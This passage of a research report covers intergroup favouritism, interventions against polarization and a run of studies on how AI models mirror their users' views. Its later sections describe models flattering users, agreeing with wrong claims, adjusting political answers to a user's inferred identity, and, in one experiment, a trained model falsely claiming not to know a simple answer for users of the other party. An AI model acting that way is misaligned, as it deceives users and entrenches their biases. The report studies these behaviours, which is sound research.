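People can also feel attached to a group that includes the outsiders. In *Behavioral evidence for global consciousness transcending national parochialism*, Liu, Choi and colleagues (2023) studied 11,063 people in China, Hong Kong, Malaysia, Singapore, Taiwan and the United States. They sorted participants into high, medium and low "global consciousness", a combination of identification with all humanity and openness to other cultures.

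One test was a prisoner's dilemma much like the one in the 42-nation survey. People high in global consciousness gave 58.7 percent to a partner from their own society and 56.0 percent to one from elsewhere, while people low in it gave 50.8 and 44.8 percent. The gap was less than half as large in the high group, even though that group also gave more to its own society. Concern for humanity seems to have added to local loyalty rather than replaced it.

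The relationship was weak, though, with differences in global consciousness accounting for less than 1 percent of the variation in favouritism. These differences were also fairly stable, as 80 percent of people kept the same profile over eight months. Liu and colleagues did not try to change anyone's outlook, so their study doesn't show whether persuading people to identify with humanity would make them treat outsiders better.

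### Bringing the groups together

In *The Nature of Prejudice* (1954), the psychologist Gordon Allport set out the best-known proposal for reducing prejudice. He argued that contact between groups works best under four conditions: the groups meet as equals, they share a goal, they have to cooperate to reach it, and the authorities or local custom support the contact. As Simpson and colleagues explain, the theory predicts that people will become less prejudiced towards the whole out-group, as well as towards the members they meet.

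Thomas Pettigrew and Linda Tropp pooled 515 studies in *A Meta-Analytic Test of Intergroup Contact Theory* (2006). People who had more contact with a group tended to be less prejudiced against it, with an average correlation of about −0.21. The relationship was stronger under Allport's conditions but usually appeared without them. Many of the studies were surveys, so the correlation may partly reflect unprejudiced people seeking out more contact. Pettigrew and Tropp found that this could not explain the whole result, because studies that gave people no choice about the contact also found an effect.

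Elizabeth Levy Paluck, Seth Green and Donald Green applied a stricter test in *The Contact Hypothesis Re-evaluated* (2019), including only the 27 studies that assigned people to contact at random and measured the outcome at least a day later. In these studies, too, contact typically reduced prejudice, but the effects on racial and ethnic prejudice were substantially weaker. None of the studies dealt with racial or ethnic prejudice in older adults, and few tested whether Allport's conditions mattered.

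Playing on a team with members of another group can weaken favouritism, but the effect may not extend far beyond the sport. In *Building Social Cohesion Between Christians and Muslims Through Soccer in Post-ISIS Iraq* (2020), Salma Mousa randomly assigned Christians displaced by the Islamic State to all-Christian football teams or to teams with some Muslim players. Those with Muslim teammates were more likely to vote for a Muslim from another team to receive a sportsmanship award, to sign up for a mixed team the next season, and to be training with Muslims six months later. But they were not substantially more likely to visit a restaurant in mostly Muslim Mosul or attend a mixed social event, and their attitudes towards Muslims did not change consistently.

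A conversation can warm people's feelings towards the other side for a while. *The promise and pitfalls of cross-partisan conversations for reducing affective polarization* describes an experiment in which Americans talked to a supporter of the other party about their perfect day. Affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and towards the other, fell by about as much as it had risen in two decades. The effect disappeared within three months. In *Cross-partisan discussions reduced political polarization between UK voters*, sympathy for supporters of other parties rose by 1.2 points on an 11-point scale immediately after a discussion, but the benefits were smaller when the two people disagreed. They might therefore be smaller for a villager and an estate resident who meet to discuss the timetable, because the two would start from a disagreement.

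### Twenty-five treatments for political hatred

These experiments used different measures and participants, so their results are hard to compare. *Megastudy testing 25 treatments to reduce antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity* (Voelkel, Stagnaro, Chu and many co-authors, 2024) tested 25 methods at once on Democrats and Republicans, in an online experiment with 32,059 participants. The researchers invited ideas from academics and campaigners and chose the 25 from 252 submissions.

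The study measured animosity by asking people how cold they felt towards the other party and having them divide 50 cents with one of its supporters. Of the 25 treatments, 23 reduced animosity. The average reduction was 5 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a rise of about 22 points in the United States between 1978 and 2016. Untreated participants gave their opponent 17.6 cents, and the treatments added 2.2 cents on average.

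A video in which pairs of British people with opposing politics get to know each other reduced animosity the most, by 10.5 points. A text saying that most Americans in both parties belong to an "exhausted majority" tired of conflict reduced it by 10.2 points, an appeal to shared American identity by 9.2, and videos of likeable people from varied backgrounds by 9.0. Learning that the parties agree more about policy than people think reduced it by a little over 3 points.

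Explaining why opponents think as they do reduced animosity even less. Asking people to imagine being born into different circumstances reduced it by 1.8 points, and describing the suffering behind an opponent's views reduced it by 2.1. This is disappointing for the theory in Alam and Gill (2026), *Partisan Animosity as Blame*, which treats animosity as a form of blame that should ease when people see the opponent's intentions differently. Earlier experiments in Alam and Gill (2024), *Partisan animosity through the lens of blame*, had better results with a longer treatment, which combined one opponent's life story with a message that experience shapes everyone's politics and a suggestion that opponents can change. Members of both parties felt less cold towards the other side. The treatments differed, so the megastudy doesn't refute the earlier findings, but it gives little reason to expect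 a large effect from explanation alone.

The megastudy also measured support for undemocratic practices, such as refusing to accept an election defeat. Only six treatments reduced this support. The most effective told people how few of their opponents supported breaking democratic rules, and reduced it by 5.8 points. A video about democracies collapsing into unrest and repression reduced it by 4.7 points. Four treatments increased it, including the "exhausted majority" text that had worked well to reduce animosity.

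Five treatments reduced support for political violence, which was already low, by at most 2.8 points each. The most effective was a video of people learning that their opponents were less extreme and less contemptuous of them than they had thought. The video about collapsing democracies increased support for violence by 2.3 points, mainly because of its effect on the most conservative Republicans. It included scenes from the 2021 attack on the US Capitol, which many Republicans consider a legitimate protest.

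Across the 25 treatments, effects on animosity correlated only weakly with effects on support for undemocratic practices (0.25) and almost not at all with effects on support for violence (−0.02). Making people like their opponents more does not reliably make them less willing to see those opponents wronged. Anyone designing advice to reduce conflict would have to decide which of these problems to address.

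Two weeks later, Voelkel and colleagues retested ten of the treatments that had reduced animosity, including the seven strongest. Six still had a significant effect, but on average the effects had shrunk to about a third of their original size. Only one of ten earlier effects on support for undemocratic practices and violence remained significant.

*Why Depolarization is Hard* (2025) pooled 77 treatments meant to reduce polarization from 25 published studies and found an average effect of 5.4 points on a 101-point scale, which faded within two weeks. Two further experiments gave people several treatments in one sitting or repeated them over time, but neither approach produced substantially larger or longer-lasting reductions.

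It is also unclear how much the warmer feelings affect behaviour. *Political polarization threatens fairness and reciprocity in the USA* (Fetchenhauer, Graczyk and colleagues, 2026) uses a game in which one player can keep $2.50 or pass it to a second player. If the first player passes it on, the second keeps the $2.50 and decides, at no personal cost, whether the first receives $3.75 or nothing. In one experiment, 34 percent of people left a political opponent with nothing, and 8 percent did so to a supporter of their own party. Many of those who left an opponent with nothing thought they ought to. In the notation used here, their b for political opponents was below zero, at least in this game.

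The researchers then showed the video that had ranked first in the megastudy to about half of 1,002 new participants. Viewers liked their opponents slightly more but did not trust them significantly more. The share who left an opponent with nothing fell from 28.5 to 21.9 percent, but the share who did this only to opponents did not fall significantly. The video may have made people a little kinder in general without much reducing their favouritism toward their own side.

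### What one adviser could change

Someone who advised only the villager could still use several of these findings. They could tell her that the estate's children have nowhere else to play, correct an exaggerated idea of the estate's demands, introduce her to one family's story, or describe both groups as residents of the same parish. Even a reminder that fades within two weeks could affect a letter she sends that afternoon. Such advice would probably have the least effect on someone who cares nothing for the estate's families or believes they deserve to lose.

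An adviser can only partly influence norms. It can truthfully tell the villager what her neighbours think about sharing the field, but one conversation with her won't change their minds. A reputation for treating the estate well is worth having only if somebody keeps track of how people treat it and others care. The council decides whether village teams have to compete with each other for slots. Contact with families from the estate depends on their willingness to meet her, and usually on a club or a school to bring them together.

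## How closely assistants mirror the people they serve

Mirroring is the degree to which an assistant's answers change with the views of the user asking. The more an assistant mirrors the villager, the less it can tell her beyond what she already believes, such as that the estate's children have nowhere else to play. Tests from 2025 and 2026 found that mirroring differs greatly between models, and between the ways an assistant can learn about its user.

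### A formula for mirroring

A simple formula shows what these tests could mean for division between groups. Suppose that views about the playing field lie on a line, where zero is an even split of the weekend slots, positive numbers favour the village and negative numbers favour the estate. Let x be the user's view and c the common position, which the assistant would take with someone it knew nothing about. The assistant answers

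c + s(x − c),

where s is the degree of mirroring. At s = 0, everyone gets the same answer. At s = 1, users hear their own views, and above 1 the assistant goes further than they did.

The user then moves a fraction w of the way from x towards the answer. Her new distance from c is

(x − c) × [1 − w(1 − s)].

The table uses c = 0 and w = 0.2 as illustrative values. The villager starts at 8 and an estate resident at −8, so they begin 16 apart.

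| Mirroring (s) | Answer to the villager | Her new view | New gap between the two | Gap multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6.4 | 12.8 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 7.2 | 14.4 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 8 | 8 | 16 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 12 | 8.8 | 17.6 | 1.1 |

Perfect mirroring leaves the gap between the two people unchanged. It misses a chance to bring them closer, but an assistant has to overshoot its users' views to drive them apart. If the effects lasted and compounded, ten conversations at s = 1.5 would multiply the gap by about 2.6, while ten at s = 0.5 would shrink it to about a third. Most of the effects in the megastudy of political hatred faded within two weeks, so the effects of real conversations would probably build up more slowly.

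### Training that rewards agreement

Companies train assistants partly on people's choices between pairs of responses. If people tend to choose the response that agrees with them, training should raise s. *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a paper by Meta researchers, looked for this tendency in three public collections of such choices, using an AI grader to score how much each response agreed with the user.

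In HH-RLHF, a dataset in which crowdworkers picked the more helpful response, they chose the more agreeable one 35.5 percent of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9 percent, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which draws on people in five countries. Preferences for agreement were often strongest when the user was right.

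The collections differed most when users made moral claims that the grader considered invalid. Chatbot Arena's voters favoured the more agreeable response to these claims by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's participants slightly favoured the less agreeable one. How much flattery a model learns from human approval may therefore depend on which people the company asks and what it asks them to judge.

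Companies also use AI judges, which score responses against a written rubric. The Meta team asked Claude to write rubrics for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The social harmony rubric rewarded responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The team then trained copies of a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, on rubrics that emphasised either one of 20 values or its opposite. On average, the models trained on the values agreed inappropriately in 39.9 percent of tests, compared with 36.9 percent for those trained on the opposites.

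The researchers chose these values because they were likely to have this effect. When they tried 20 random values, the differences went in both directions. A well-meant rubric can teach a model to agree too readily, but the experiment doesn't show how often this happens in commercial training.

### Telling the assistant who you are

To tailor its answers to a user's views, a model needs some indication of what those views are. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) measured how six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, respond when users state their politics. They gave the models questions from surveys of Americans and compared the answers with those of Democrats and Republicans.

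On the 500 questions that divided the parties most, the models' answers were closer to the Democrats' 70 to 77 percent of the time. When the researchers added a line in which the user identified as a conservative Republican and asked for the model's view, that share fell to between 14 and 43 percent, depending on the model. It rose to between 85 and 93 percent when the user identified as a progressive Democrat.

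The answers moved about eight times as far towards the Republican as towards the Democrat. The formula can produce this difference with the same s for everyone, so it need not mean that the models adapt more strongly to conservatives. The answer moves by s(x − c), which is small for a Democratic user if c is already close to the typical Democrat's view. Consistent with this, the models that leaned furthest left at the start moved furthest right for the Republican (a correlation of 0.80), but six models make a small sample, and a model that starts further left has more room to move right.

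Törnberg and Schimmel also asked the models which answer the user wanted to hear. When the models had no information about the user, 75 percent of their replies named the option that Democrats favour, compared with 87 percent for the progressive user and 19 percent for the conservative one. When asked who the user probably was, the models usually described a researcher, pollster or academic. The common position c may therefore already include some mirroring of an imagined user. Models can misreport why they answer as they do, so the researchers treat these replies only as evidence of how the models respond to the question.

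A user who writes "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" may also seem to be asking for a conservative answer. Törnberg and Schimmel accept that this probably explains part of the shift, but argue that it can't explain all.

Most people reveal their politics less directly. *AI Pandering* (2026) tested ChatGPT and Grok using AI-driven "users" who had different political personas but didn't state their ideology. They discussed immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety, and the chatbots moved towards the user's initial view in 60 to 90 percent of conversations. The chatbots also recommended different news sources to different personas and expressed different levels of confidence in the same facts. The effect was strongest for extreme personas. Real users may be less consistent than simulated ones. Movement towards the user shows that s is above zero, but not whether it reaches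 1.

An older experiment, reported in *Filter bubbles and affective polarization in user-personalized large language model outputs*, comes closer to testing for in-group favouritism. Researchers told ChatGPT-3.5 a user's political affiliation and then asked it factual questions about public figures and organisations. It tended to describe politicians and media outlets on the user's side more positively, even though it had not been asked to support the user's opinions.

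### What the assistant remembers

ChatGPT can remember past conversations and follow "custom instructions", which users write to apply to every conversation. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, tested both features by giving ChatGPT (then running GPT-4o) views on abortion, gun rights, vaccination and diversity programmes. One set of views was typical of Republicans and the other of Democrats, with no party named in either. The researchers then asked it eight questions on other subjects.

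With either feature, the answers followed the politics that the views implied. The Republican persona's answers mentioned the economy and local matters more, while the Democratic persona's mentioned democracy and global matters more. The study was small and relied mainly on reading and comparing the answers. It also showed that ChatGPT's memory can be unpredictable. ChatGPT saved nothing when the researchers stated the views up to ten times, so they had to discuss and justify them. It saved the Democratic persona's view on abortion after eight messages, but hadn't saved the Republican persona's support for gun rights after eleven.

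*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* used real chat histories instead of invented personas. Over two weeks, 38 American students sent a chatbot an average of 90 queries each. The researchers turned each student's history into a short memory profile. They then gave several models personal disputes in which Reddit users had judged the person asking to be in the wrong, and counted the responses that didn't hint that the person was wrong.

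Adding a memory profile raised that share by an estimated 45 percentage points in Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 in Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 in GPT 4.1 Mini. The full conversations raised it by only 12, 2 and 4 points, although they contained more information about the student. The profiles came with an instruction to personalise the answer, which may have mattered more than the details about the student.

The students also rated how closely the models' explanations of political topics reflected their own views. On average, access to a student's history made no significant difference to these ratings. It made a significant difference when the student said the model had inferred their politics accurately, but only about a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale. GPT 4.1 Mini described the politics of 71 percent of the students accurately enough, and Claude Sonnet 4 did so for 45 percent. Two weeks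 of ordinary questions seem to be a much weaker political signal than openly stating a party loyalty, although the two experiments used different measures.

The Meta team tested a larger set of 14 models with invented users. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points in Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else made little difference. A long conversation about maths and science between the profile and the question reduced the effect to 2.4 points.

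How open users seemed to disagreement mattered more than their profiles did. Even when the models had no personal information, they agreed inappropriately with 34.2 percent of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement, and 14 percent from those who seemed open to it. If the villager writes as though the matter is settled, her assistant may be less likely to correct her, regardless of what it has stored about her.

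Personalisation can also narrow what an assistant suggests. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models advice questions from 50 personas in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*. For each question, they pooled the options from all answers into a list of about 20, identified which would be useful to each persona, and checked how many of those useful options the personalised answers included. On average, profiles and retrieved memories worsened the study's measure of narrowing by 41.7 percent and its measure of sycophancy by 61.7 percent.

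An assistant that remembered the villager's years of fundraising might therefore help her defend the village's slots without suggesting a joint village and estate team. The formula would not detect this omission, because the assistant can leave out an option without taking a more extreme position.

Newer models don't consistently mirror users less. GPT 5.1 showed no significant rise in agreement when given a student's memory profile, but the slightly older GPT-5 was one of the two models whose political answers changed most when the user claimed to be a conservative Republican. A model that avoids flattering users in personal disputes may still mirror their politics.

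### Choosing an assistant that already agrees

Users can also get agreeable answers by choosing an assistant that already shares their views. In the formula, this changes c but not s. If the villager, at 8, picks an assistant that tells everyone 8, she hears what a perfect mirror would have told her. A milder neighbour at 4 who picks the same assistant would move to 4.8, the same as with an assistant that has c = 0 and s = 2. Moderate people who choose a partisan assistant can therefore become more extreme, even if the assistant doesn't mirror anyone.

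There are signs of this kind of sorting on the social network X, where users can ask the chatbots Grok and Perplexity to check a post. *@Grok Is This True?* analysed 1,671,841 such requests from February to September 2025. People who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, while the reverse was true of Perplexity. The study covers only requests to check posts on one platform, so the pattern may not hold for assistants in general.

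The number of partisan assistants is also growing. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* tested five mainstream chatbots and two openly political ones with political quizzes. Of these, only Grok had changed noticeably in response to the shift in Washington's politics, but new chatbots were appearing on conservative social media sites.

In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026), 293 Americans chose between two chatbots for checking political headlines. The left-leaning chatbot drew on outlets such as The Guardian and Mother Jones, and the right-leaning one on outlets such as Fox News and Breitbart. Among liberals, 88.8 percent chose the left-leaning chatbot, as did 75.4 percent of moderates, while 64.2 percent of conservatives chose the right-leaning one.

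The chatbot's politics mattered much less once people used it. In another experiment, 412 people used both chatbots. When a chatbot correctly confirmed a true headline, trust in that headline rose by an average of 0.93 points on a five-point scale, and when it correctly rejected a false one, trust fell by 0.78. Whether the chatbot shared the user's politics made little difference, except that a chatbot with opposing politics was less effective at convincing people of true headlines that didn't suit their own side.

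Both chatbots had to cite independent fact-checkers where possible, and both labelled at least 80 percent of headlines correctly. They gave the same answer on most headlines despite their different politics. Partisan assistants may diverge much more on a question that no fact-checker can settle, such as who deserves the playing field. He and colleagues also found that people followed the chatbots when the chatbots were wrong. Trust in a true headline fell by about a point when the chatbot called it false.

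People also prefer an assistant that agrees with them even when they didn't choose the assistant. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2026) asked 1,000 people in the UK for their opinions on one of five topics, such as higher taxes for the rich or quotas for women in leadership. Each person then discussed the topic for three to five minutes with a version of GPT-5 told to argue for or against it.

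Participants trusted the assistant more when it shared their opinion. They also found it warmer, more competent and more persuasive, and were more satisfied with it. The correlations were modest, at about 0.29 for trust in the assistant that argued in favour and 0.24 for the one that argued against. Matching the assistant's personality to the user's did not have these benefits, and introverts trusted an introverted assistant less than extroverts did.

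Although participants rated the like-minded assistant as more persuasive, they changed their opinions more after talking to one that disagreed with them. The formula predicts this larger change even if w is the same for both assistants, because a disagreeing answer is further from the user's starting point. But every participant talked to an assistant, so the experiment can't separate the assistants' influence from the tendency of people with strong opinions to give more moderate answers when asked again.

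If this result holds up, users will tend to prefer the assistants that do least to change their minds. A company that chose its models by user satisfaction could then increase mirroring without intending to.

### What the model brings of its own

An assistant's starting position also matters because mirroring begins there. *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Hindi, 2026) reports on a Washington Post test in which ChatGPT most often gave left-leaning arguments on controversial questions, while Gemini gave arguments from both sides. A conservative and a liberal who use the same assistant may therefore begin at different distances from its starting position.

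Models can also learn favouritism from text. In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2025) had 77 language models complete sentences beginning with phrases such as "We are". Nearly all the base models, which have had no training as assistants, favoured "us" and disparaged "them", as did some of the models with further training.

In an earlier version of the study, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2023), which covered 56 models, the odds of a positive sentence were 93 percent higher after "We are" than after "They are". If 30 in 100 "They are" sentences were positive, for example, about 45 in 100 "We are" sentences would be. The odds of a negative sentence were 115 percent higher after "They are". Web text written by people showed the same bias, with corresponding figures of 68 and 69 percent.

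The researchers then trained some of the models on posts by American partisans, which raised the two figures to 361 and 550 percent. When they removed positive sentences about "us" and negative sentences about "them" from the posts before training the small model GPT-2, its bias fell to roughly the original level or lower. The models in both versions of the study are old, so the results are better evidence of where the bias comes from than of how today's assistants behave.

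"We" can refer to any group. Text that follows the word is usually warm, so an assistant drafting a letter in the village's name might write warmly about the village, and would do the same for the estate. The sentence-completion test doesn't show whether this happens, because the models weren't writing for a user with a group of their own.

Models also make systematic errors about what other people believe. Dolan (2026), in *Scientists tested AI's moral compass*, describes a study in which several models, including GPT-4o, estimated how the average person in each of 48 countries would answer a moral questionnaire. Compared with the answers of 90,802 people, the models' estimates of moral concern were too high for Western countries and too low elsewhere, with the largest errors in the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa. The models also underestimated moral concern in non-Western countries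 when tested in local languages such as Arabic and Urdu.

The models in this study were predicting other people's judgements. Their errors matter for mirroring because an assistant can only mirror what it infers about a user, but they don't reveal the models' own default morality. A stereotype can make an assistant overshoot the user's actual position even when s is below 1. Suppose the villager is at 4, but her assistant infers from her postcode and her fundraising that she is at 8. With c = 0 and s = 0.75, it would answer 6 and draw her further from the estate.

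A model could also favor users who share its own preferences. Researchers tried to teach this to Qwen3-14B, an openly available model, by giving it preferences about fruit. In about 4,000 training examples, the model agreed with a user's opinion on an unrelated question if the user shared its fruit preference and disagreed otherwise. The behavior didn't carry over to tests with film preferences and philosophy questions, where the model responded much as it had before training.

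In a second experiment, they trained the model to help users who shared its taste in fruit and to give evasive answers to those who didn't. This habit spread weakly to politics. When told that it strongly supported the Democratic Party and that the user was a Republican, the model claimed not to know the answer to a simple question about prime numbers. The effect disappeared when the instructions only hinted at the user's party. The researchers judged this by reading examples and didn't measure how often it happened. The experiments used one fairly small model and can't rule out stronger effects from other kinds of training, but they suggest that this sort of loyalty doesn't spread easily.

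### Do assistants pull people towards the mainstream?

Contrary to this worry, John Burn-Murdoch of the Financial Times has argued that AI tends to move users towards mainstream and expert opinion, while social media moves them towards the fringes (summarised in Semafor's *AI flattery makes you meaner, study finds*, 2026). Social media companies profit from attention and can blame their users for harmful content. AI companies' customers usually want accurate information, and they hold the companies responsible for mistakes.

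In terms of the formula, Burn-Murdoch claims that s is below 1 and c is close to expert opinion. The first part has some support. If the six models in Törnberg and Schimmel's experiment had fully adopted a typical Republican's views, almost none of their answers would have stayed closer to the Democrats', but between 14 and 43 percent did. However, averages can hide conversations that overshoot. The chatbots in *AI Pandering* sometimes encouraged users to act on their views in the real world, and ChatGPT added grievances that the objector to the 160 homes hadn't raised.

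The second part is harder to assess because assistants don't all share the same c. An UnHerd article (2026), which calls the analysis questionable at best, notes that Burn-Murdoch places ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek on the centre-left and Grok on the centre-right. Suppose that liberals at −8 use an assistant at −2, conservatives at 8 use one at 2, and neither assistant mirrors its users. Both groups would move inwards, but towards positions 4 apart rather than the same point. A mild conservative at 1 who used the assistant at 2 would move outwards. Assistants can therefore moderate people even when each side uses a different one, as long as each assistant is more moderate than its users.

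The formula also does not measure certainty. After a month of perfect mirroring, the villager could still be at 8 but much surer that she is right, which would make her harder to persuade later. An assistant could have this effect by expressing more confidence in facts that suit her.

It also does not measure warmth towards the other group. The villager's view of the timetable could stay the same while she came to care less about the estate's families, or an assistant could move her towards an even split and leave her resenting them. Most of these tests concern political opinions, factual claims or personal disputes, and none measured whether an assistant adopts the weights its user gives to insiders and outsiders.

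The formula also omits the conversation that the assistant replaces, which Burn-Murdoch's comparison with social media takes into account. At w = 0.2 and s = 1.2, an assistant would multiply the villager's distance from c by 1.04. If an evening in the village Facebook group would have multiplied it by 1.1, the assistant would leave her closer to the estate than the group would have, but further away than when she started.

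## What talking with an agreeing assistant does to the user

An agreeing assistant makes the villager more partial only if its agreement changes what she thinks or does. Experiments in 2025 and 2026 tested whether agreement changes people, with results that seem to conflict. Chatbots that took the user's side left people more certain they had been right in personal quarrels and slightly more extreme in their politics. But when people made decisions for money, an agreeing chatbot made their choices less extreme. Much of the apparent conflict comes from differences in what the researchers compared the agreeing chatbot with and what people were deciding about.

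### Quarrels with other people

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how often 11 AI models endorsed something a user had done or planned to do. They compared the models' answers to 3,027 requests for advice with answers from Reddit users and professional advice columnists. Among answers that took a clear side, people endorsed the user 39 percent of the time and the models about 87 percent.

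The paper's summary gives the overall difference as "49% more often than humans", but the figure only makes sense as percentage points. The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* describes the chart for the advice questions in percentage points, with individual models 38 to 55 points above the human rate of 39 percent. The other comparison with people used 2,000 disputes from a Reddit forum, all chosen because readers had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. The models sided with that person in 51 percent of cases and the readers in none, so a percentage increase can't be calculated. The average gap was 48 points for the advice questions and 51 for the disputes, and the mean of the two is 49.5. The models endorsed people seeking advice more than twice as often as humans did, so reading the 49 as an ordinary percentage understates the gap.

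The researchers calculated the gap only from answers that took a side. A typical model took a side on 885 of the 3,027 advice questions. The models also differed widely. In the Reddit disputes, Gemini sided with the person at fault 18 percent of the time and Qwen 79 percent.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States to see how this kind of agreement affects users. In two of them, 1,605 people imagined being the person at fault in one of four Reddit disputes and read a reply that either took their side or told them they were wrong. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it over eight turns with a version of GPT-4o instructed to either approve or disapprove of what they had done.

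After these live conversations, people whose chatbot had approved rated themselves about one point (25 percent) higher on a seven-point scale of how right they had been. They were about half a point (10 percent) less willing to apologise, improve the situation or change their own behaviour. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes, where this willingness was 21 and 28 percent lower. When participants in those disputes wrote a message to the other person, half of those who had read an approving reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with three quarters of those who had read a critical one. Making the tone friendlier or more machine-like did not significantly change how people judged the dispute, nor did telling them the reply came from an AI.

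The approving chatbot also raised the other person's point of view much less often than the critical one did, in fewer than 10 percent of its replies, according to an earlier version of the paper with the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). This may be why people became less willing to make amends, although the experiment didn't separate this effect from that of the chatbot's approval. The students in Amsterdam gave less to their own team when they knew that their gifts harmed outsiders. An assistant that agreed with the villager by leaving the estate's families out of the conversation would keep that kind of knowledge from her.

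The main weakness of these experiments is that every participant saw a chatbot's verdict before making up their mind. The disapproving chatbot in the live conversations had instructions to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The differences could therefore come from approval making people more stubborn, criticism making them more contrite, or both. The researchers considered a neutral reply, but found that people often took it as approval.

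### Opinions about politics

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) did include a neutral comparison in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, which reports three experiments with 3,285 people on four political topics. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the first experiment, in which 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with GPT-4o. Some discussed gun control with the standard model, some with a version instructed to validate their views, and some with a version instructed to challenge them. A control group talked to the chatbot about owning dogs and cats.

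*What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that a validating chatbot made people's attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme and raised their certainty by 4.04 points. A challenging chatbot made attitudes 2.28 points less extreme than in the control group. The standard model did not make attitudes significantly more extreme, although the researchers had expected it to. The evidence that sycophancy pushes people towards political extremes therefore comes from chatbots the researchers had told to be sycophantic.

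The second experiment used GPT-5 and turned to abortion, immigration and universal healthcare. The third, with 1,183 people and models from three companies, separated the effect of giving facts from the effect of validating the user. Some chatbots offered facts about the topic, while others validated or disagreed with the user without giving any. People who talked to an agreeing chatbot ended up with more extreme attitudes than those who talked to a disagreeing one, but only when the chatbots gave facts.

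One-sided facts affected what people thought, while validation affected how much they enjoyed the conversation. A company could therefore remove the compliments from its assistant without much reducing the assistant's influence on opinions. If the villager's assistant told her only about the money her neighbours had raised and the years they had spent maintaining the field, it could make her less sympathetic to the estate while keeping a neutral tone. She probably wouldn't notice the bias, since participants generally saw the agreeing chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeing ones as highly biased.

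### Decisions for money

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) compared people who used a chatbot with people who had no conversation. About 1,500 Americans each made ten decisions, drawn at random from a set of 30. Real money was at stake in 24 of the 30, which included investing, estimating a tax bill, giving to a stranger and paying into a shared fund.

Participants read about a decision and said which way they were leaning, for example towards sending a stranger "little or nothing" or "a substantial amount". They then either decided immediately or first discussed the decision for about three minutes with a chatbot running on GPT-5.2 or GPT-4o. Conlon and Schwardmann defined polarization as the difference between the average choices of people who had leaned in opposite directions. Without a chatbot, this gap was 1.03 standard deviations.

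The standard chatbot was sycophantic by the study's measures. On average, 62 percent of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning, and it was more agreeable than disagreeable in all 30 tasks. Yet after talking to it, people who had leaned towards a higher choice moved down by 0.11 standard deviations, and people who had leaned towards a lower one moved up by 0.10. The gap between the two groups shrank by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth.

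Another version of the chatbot was also told to help people feel confident in their leaning and their reasons for it. This raised the share of supporting considerations to 77 percent and removed most of the moderating effect. The gap was 0.03 standard deviations narrower than without a chatbot, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change. The margin of error runs from about 0.10 narrower to 0.04 wider, so even this chatbot is unlikely to have pushed people's choices much further apart on average.

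Conlon and Schwardmann described the experiment to 249 experts, mostly from economics, psychology and computer science, and asked them to predict the effect of a sycophantic chatbot. Of these, 82.3 percent wrongly predicted that it would polarize people's choices. Most of the experts who correctly predicted that it would moderate them expected people to react against the flattery. If that were the explanation, the more sycophantic chatbot should have moderated people's choices more, but it moderated them less.

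Conlon and Schwardmann think the chatbot moderated people because it also told them things they hadn't considered. Someone who leans one way has probably overlooked some reasons to go the other way, so even a few opposing points can have an effect. In tasks with a correct answer, the errors of people who talked to the standard chatbot were 0.12 standard deviations smaller than those of people who didn't. The balance of arguments also predicted the chatbot's effect on choices better than its agreeableness or flattery did, which fits Rathje and colleagues' finding that one-sided facts are what move opinion.

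### Giving and shared funds

Two of the tasks closely resemble the games psychologists use to study favouritism. In the giving task, participants could send any part of $3 to a randomly chosen participant. The experimenters doubled whatever they sent, but there was a 10 percent chance that it would be lost. The public-goods task was a smaller version of the pool game Greene describes. Three people each had $3 and could pay any part of it into a pool. The experimenters multiplied the pool by 1.2 and split it equally, so each person would end with $3.60 if everyone paid in everything.

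Neither task showed a significant increase in polarization with the standard chatbot. In the only one of the 30 that came close, people said how much they would pay for two bags of coffee. The effect also did not differ significantly between moral tasks and the rest. But each task had only about 170 decisions made with the standard chatbot and about 170 without one. By a rough calculation, the estimate for a single task could be off by 0.4 standard deviations in either direction, so the experiment can't rule out a moderate polarizing effect on giving alone.

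Two of the published conversations show how a chatbot might affect cooperation. Both participants were leaning towards paying little into the shared fund. One talked to the standard chatbot, which pointed out that everyone would end up with less if they all held back, and worked out the $3.60. This participant paid in $1.61. The other talked to the more sycophantic chatbot and remarked that people tend not to be generous. The chatbot called this experience "a valuable guide", and the participant paid in nothing. The researchers picked these conversations as illustrations, so they don't prove that the chatbots caused the difference, but the second shows an assistant confirming a user's low expectations of others. In the experiments on favouritism, low expectations of outsiders were one of the main reasons for treating them worse.

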